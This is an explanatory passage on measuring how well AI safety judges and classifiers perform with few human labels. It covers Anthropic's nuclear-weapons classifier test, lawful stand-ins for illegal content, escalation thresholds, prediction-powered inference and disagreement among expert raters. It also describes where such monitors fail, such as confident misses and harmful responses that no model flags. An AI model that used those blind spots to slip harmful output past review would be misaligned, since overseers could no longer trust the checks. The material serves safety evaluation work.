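FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, and that Anthropic used synthetic ones to protect its users' privacy. The arrangement also protected the agency's secrets, because an expert can confirm or reject a label without revealing the classified reason for it.

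In this test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning nuclear weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its misses were therefore 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, which implies that about 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, zero false alarms is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

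Even a low false-alarm rate matters when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones. A classifier that catches 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 1,000 false alarms, more than ten for every correct one.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier passed, so its missed-harm rate in real use can't be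 calculated.

The classifier also had an easier task than a preference judge would. It separates weapons queries from coursework and news, whereas a preference judge would have to decide which of two weapons answers gives more real help. The NNSA could in principle review such pairs in the same way, but a company without access to secrets would struggle to write realistic ones, and a realistic answer might itself be restricted. Synthetic cases are therefore better for testing whether a model can tell dangerous queries from harmless ones than for testing whether it can rank dangerous answers.

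Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the classifier is needed, which is a separate question from whether it is accurate. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises Khlaaf's view that a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier has little to protect if Claude never had nuclear secrets.

### Lawful stand-ins for illegal content

When the law forbids anyone to create or hold the material, a developer can test on something lawful that resembles it. Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online, describes this practice in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). The group recommends having lawyers and child safety specialists decide which risks a company can test directly and which call for "lawful proxies or adjacent scenarios".

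A developer might check whether a judge detects that an adult user is posing as a teenager, or that a response helps someone get round an age check. These cases test whether the judge can identify the behaviour that surrounds an offence. They don't show how it would rank two illegal responses, so the developer still has to assume that it would perform similarly on those. The Technology Coalition accepts that legal limits restrict what testing can reveal, but maintains that the results are useful.

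Medical researchers measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks, which would take too long. They can trust this substitute only because other studies have compared it with heart attacks. An organisation with legal permission could test lawful stand-ins in the same way, by running judges on both the stand-ins and the illegal cases and publishing only the error rates. If judges that did well on the stand-ins also did well on the illegal cases, other developers could rely on the stand-ins with more confidence. The UK's new power to authorise testers might eventually permit such a comparison, depending on the conditions ministers attach.

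Stand-ins don't remove all legal risk, because a test can produce illegal material unintentionally. The coalition advises companies to have a reporting procedure ready. It has also created a standard form for reporting AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. The form identifies material that came from testing, so that investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect.

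### Small samples labelled by specialists

A few specialists, vetted where necessary and protected by limited hours and paid support, can also label a sample of the severe material itself. The number of labels needed depends on how much certainty the developer wants. If specialists identify 59 harmful responses and the judge catches them all, its missed-harm rate is probably below 5%, at the 95% confidence level. If the judge misses one, the same conclusion requires 93 harmful responses. To show that the rate is below 1%, the judge would have to catch all of 299 harmful responses. This is a manageable amount of distressing text, since four specialists sharing the 299 responses, with two reading each one, would each read about 150.

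The harder problem is finding the harmful responses that the judge has passed. Specialists who read only what the judge flags can find its false alarms but none of these. They may also find almost no harmful responses in a random sample of what it passes. A developer can improve their chances by having a second model mark suspicious responses among those passed and giving specialists more of the marked ones.

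Suppose a judge passes 10,000 responses and a second model flags 500 of them as suspicious. Specialists read a random 100 of the 500 and a random 100 of the other 9,500.

| | Responses passed by the judge | Read by specialists | Found harmful | Estimated harmful | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious to the second model | 500 | 100 | 20 | 100 | about 140 |
| Not suspicious | 9,500 | 100 | 0 | 0 | about 280 |

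The second model helped the specialists find harm quickly, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about the responses that neither model flagged, which would include any harmful ones that both models missed. The developer can reduce this uncertainty only by having specialists read more of these responses, which is tedious and expensive but causes less distress than reading the flagged ones.

### Passing uncertain cases on

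A developer can reserve human labels for the cases where the judge is unsure. In this approach, called escalation, uncertain cases go to a stronger judge or to a person, as with the confidence gate in the Jev experiments. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to choose a confidence threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

The developer picks a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerable chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The method then finds a threshold λ such that

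P(judge agrees with people, given that its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. If both are set at 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance of having chosen a threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 90% of the time.

To find the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set, a sample of pairs that people have labelled. Starting with the strictest threshold, the method counts how often the judge's confident verdicts disagree with the human labels. It then calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. If this upper limit is no more than α, the method repeats the test with a slightly lower threshold. Once the limit exceeds α, it stops and keeps the previous threshold.

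Suppose α and δ are both 0.1. At one threshold, the judge is confident about 200 calibration pairs and wrong on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit on the error rate is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge is confident about 300 pairs and wrong on 27, or 9%. That is below the 10% target, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, so the method rejects the threshold.

Using the observed rate alone would be much less reliable. Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo on summaries and reached their target of 90% agreement in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their own method reached it in 90.8%, evaluating 55.7% of the pairs and leaving the others without a verdict. On conversations with chatbots, where the target was 85%, their method evaluated 63.2% of the pairs and reached the target in 91.0% of splits. Only 17.5% of those verdicts came from GPT-4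 Turbo, and the rest came from cheaper models.

The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide because it overestimated how often people would agree with the verdict. Jung and colleagues got a better measure by showing the judge a few examples of one annotator's choices, asking for a verdict, and repeating this for up to five annotators. They treated differences between the verdicts as a sign of low confidence. The pairs that the judges then declined to evaluate were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of human annotators supported the majority choice on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs that the judges evaluated.

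#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers average agreement over all the confident verdicts, so it can hold even if the judge is wrong about every severe pair, as long as those pairs are rare. A developer who wants a guarantee for severe pairs has to calibrate on severe pairs. With δ at 0.1, even if the judge makes no mistakes, calibration takes at least 22 confident verdicts on such pairs to guarantee 90% agreement, 45 for 95% and 230 for 99%.

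The proof also assumes that the calibration pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs that the judge will see later. Jung and colleagues tested a small departure from this assumption by calibrating on responses from one group of models and testing on responses from another. The guarantee still held more than 90% of the time. This is useful evidence for a developer whose policy is new, but both sets came from the same collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Moving from chat to weapons chemistry is a much larger change, which the proof does not cover. Reinforcement learning also breaks the assumption, because the policy's responses change during training.

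Escalation, like the confidence gate, leaves confident misses unreviewed, so the developer should also send specialists a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts.

### Correcting a judge's estimates with a few labels

If a developer only wants to know how often a policy gives harmful responses, a few human labels can correct a large number of AI verdicts. The developer has the judge evaluate everything, has specialists label a small random sample, and uses the sample to measure how far the judge is out. The corrected estimate is

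judge's safe rate on the large set + (specialists' safe rate − judge's safe rate, both on the small sample).

Suppose the judge labels 97% of 100,000 responses safe. In a random sample of 200, it labels 195 safe (97.5%), while specialists label 190 safe (95%). The judge overstates the safe share by 2.5 points in the sample, and subtracting this from 97% gives a corrected estimate of 94.5%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Its estimates are right on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the specialists' labels are correct and the sample is random.

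The bias disappears, but the uncertainty from using only 200 labels does not. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can reduce it. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then adding the judge's verdicts is worth, at best, multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

If 5% of responses are harmful and a judge misses half of them but raises no false alarms, ρ² is 0.49 and the formula gives 1.95. Adding unlimited AI verdicts to 200 specialist labels therefore makes the estimate about as precise as 390 specialist labels alone would, and reduces the margin of error from about 3.0 percentage points to 2.2. Although this judge agrees with people on 97.5% of responses, it saves slightly less than half of the labels.

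#### Why a weak judge saves so little

Dorner and colleagues also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels. No other unbiased way of combining the same two sets of verdicts can do better without extra information about the individual prompts.

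In a safety evaluation, the evaluated model "succeeds" when its response is safe, so the limit applies whenever the judge is wrong at least as often as the model gives harmful responses. A well-trained model rarely gives harmful responses, so its judge must be very accurate to avoid the limit. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that is 99.8% accurate makes twice as many errors as the model, and the developer still needs at least half as many specialist labels as it would without the judge.

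A more accurate judge can save more human labels. If it makes one fifth as many errors as the model it judges, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. This could happen where judging is much easier than answering well, as when a judge only has to notice that a response contains a slur. It is less likely for severe technical material, where judging takes as much knowledge as answering. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on general knowledge and chatbot quality, and found that the saving exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of a yes or no helped a little.

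The saving can also be zero. A judge that never flags anything replaces no specialist labels, however often it agrees with people.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct detections and false alarms in the estimate, and lets those rates differ between kinds of response. This suits a judge that performs well on ordinary material but poorly on severe material. But the developer would need some information about the rates for severe material, and specialist labels are again the best source.

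### When experts disagree

All these methods treat the specialist's label as correct. But specialists disagree on how to label some severe material even after training together, so it is unclear which label an accurate judge would give.

Jafari and colleagues at Stanford measured how consistently three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, then each rated every response on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

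The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598), and least about responses to people with ADHD (0.461). The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures was statistically significant but modest for a five-point scale.

Much of the disagreement arose because the experts wanted different things from a chatbot. One quality they scored was whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for this, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A scored 4, C gave 163 a 2. Both experts understood the scoring guide, so more practice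 with it would not have changed this.

The study is weaker evidence about preference labels than about scores. Its intraclass correlation counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but an expert who scores everything one point lower than a colleague would still rank every pair in the same order. The three psychiatrists might therefore have agreed more often about which of two responses was safer. On the chatbot's limits, however, Expert C would have called most pairs a tie.

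Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scores inconsistently. They state that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later interpret C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 was the best score, C saw the least danger and so wasn't consistently strict. The evidence about the chatbot's limits doesn't depend on which reading is correct.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession, but when the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers were again almost evenly split (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing*, 2026).

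#### Experts and the public

*DICES Dataset* shows a different kind of disagreement, between specialists and ordinary raters. Trust-and-safety experts disagreed with the majority of a varied crowd on 34% of 350 conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of the 350, and the reverse happened in 4%. A judge that copied the crowd perfectly would therefore seem to miss a lot of harm if the developer checked it against the experts' labels. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels may partly reflect company policy.

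The dataset contains safety ratings from people of different ages, ethnic groups and genders, who were recruited to see whether their judgments varied between groups. Agreement within a group varied by group and by measure. Latine raters agreed with each other most on one measure, and white raters did on two others. A developer who hired annotators from only one group could get consistent labels and wrongly conclude that there was little to disagree about.

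#### Averaging or preserving disagreement

The usual response to disagreement is to average the ratings or take a majority vote. This works well when raters are estimating the same thing and make unrelated mistakes. Two toxicologists who disagree about a dangerous dose may both be somewhat wrong, and the average may be closer to the truth than either estimate. Averaging also gives the developer a single label, which most training methods require.

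Jafari and colleagues reply that an average of different standards may represent nobody's standard. If A scores a response 4 and C scores it 2, the average is 3, which neither expert would defend. Recruiting more experts makes the average more stable but no more meaningful. Jafari told Stanford HAI that the disagreement should be preserved rather than averaged away.

To preserve disagreement among experts, the researchers suggest asking them to state their approach before they start, and recording it with every rating. Developers would average ratings only for qualities on which experts agree reasonably well, and treat strong disagreement as a reason for the model to be more cautious or for a person to review the conversation. The developer of a crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose approach suits callers in immediate danger. The choice is less obvious for the developer of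 a general chatbot, because the next user may be in crisis or only curious.

Whether to average the experts' judgments or preserve their disagreement depends on what they disagree about. Averaging makes sense when the facts are uncertain. When their standards conflict, someone at the developer has to choose between them, and an average only hides that choice. Preserving the disagreement makes the choice visible, but the policy still has to either include the reminder that it is an AI or leave it out. Sometimes one response can satisfy everyone. For example, a brief reminder in a response that also suggests professional help would probably have pleased both A and C.

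A soft label records how experts split, such as [0.67, 0.33] when two of three prefer response A, but not why they disagreed.

When experts disagree, the developer can tell whether a judge favors one expert's standard only by comparing it with each expert separately. Suppose three experts agree with each other on 70% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them 70% of the time on average, so it looks as good as another expert. If it agrees with expert A on 85% of pairs, B on 70% and C on 55%, its judgments largely follow A's standard, and the policy will too.

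That comparison requires several experts to read the same material. When the text is distressing, this exposes more people to it. When the material is classified or dangerous, only one person may have both the knowledge and the permission to read it. That person's labels will look consistent because there are no other labels to compare them with.
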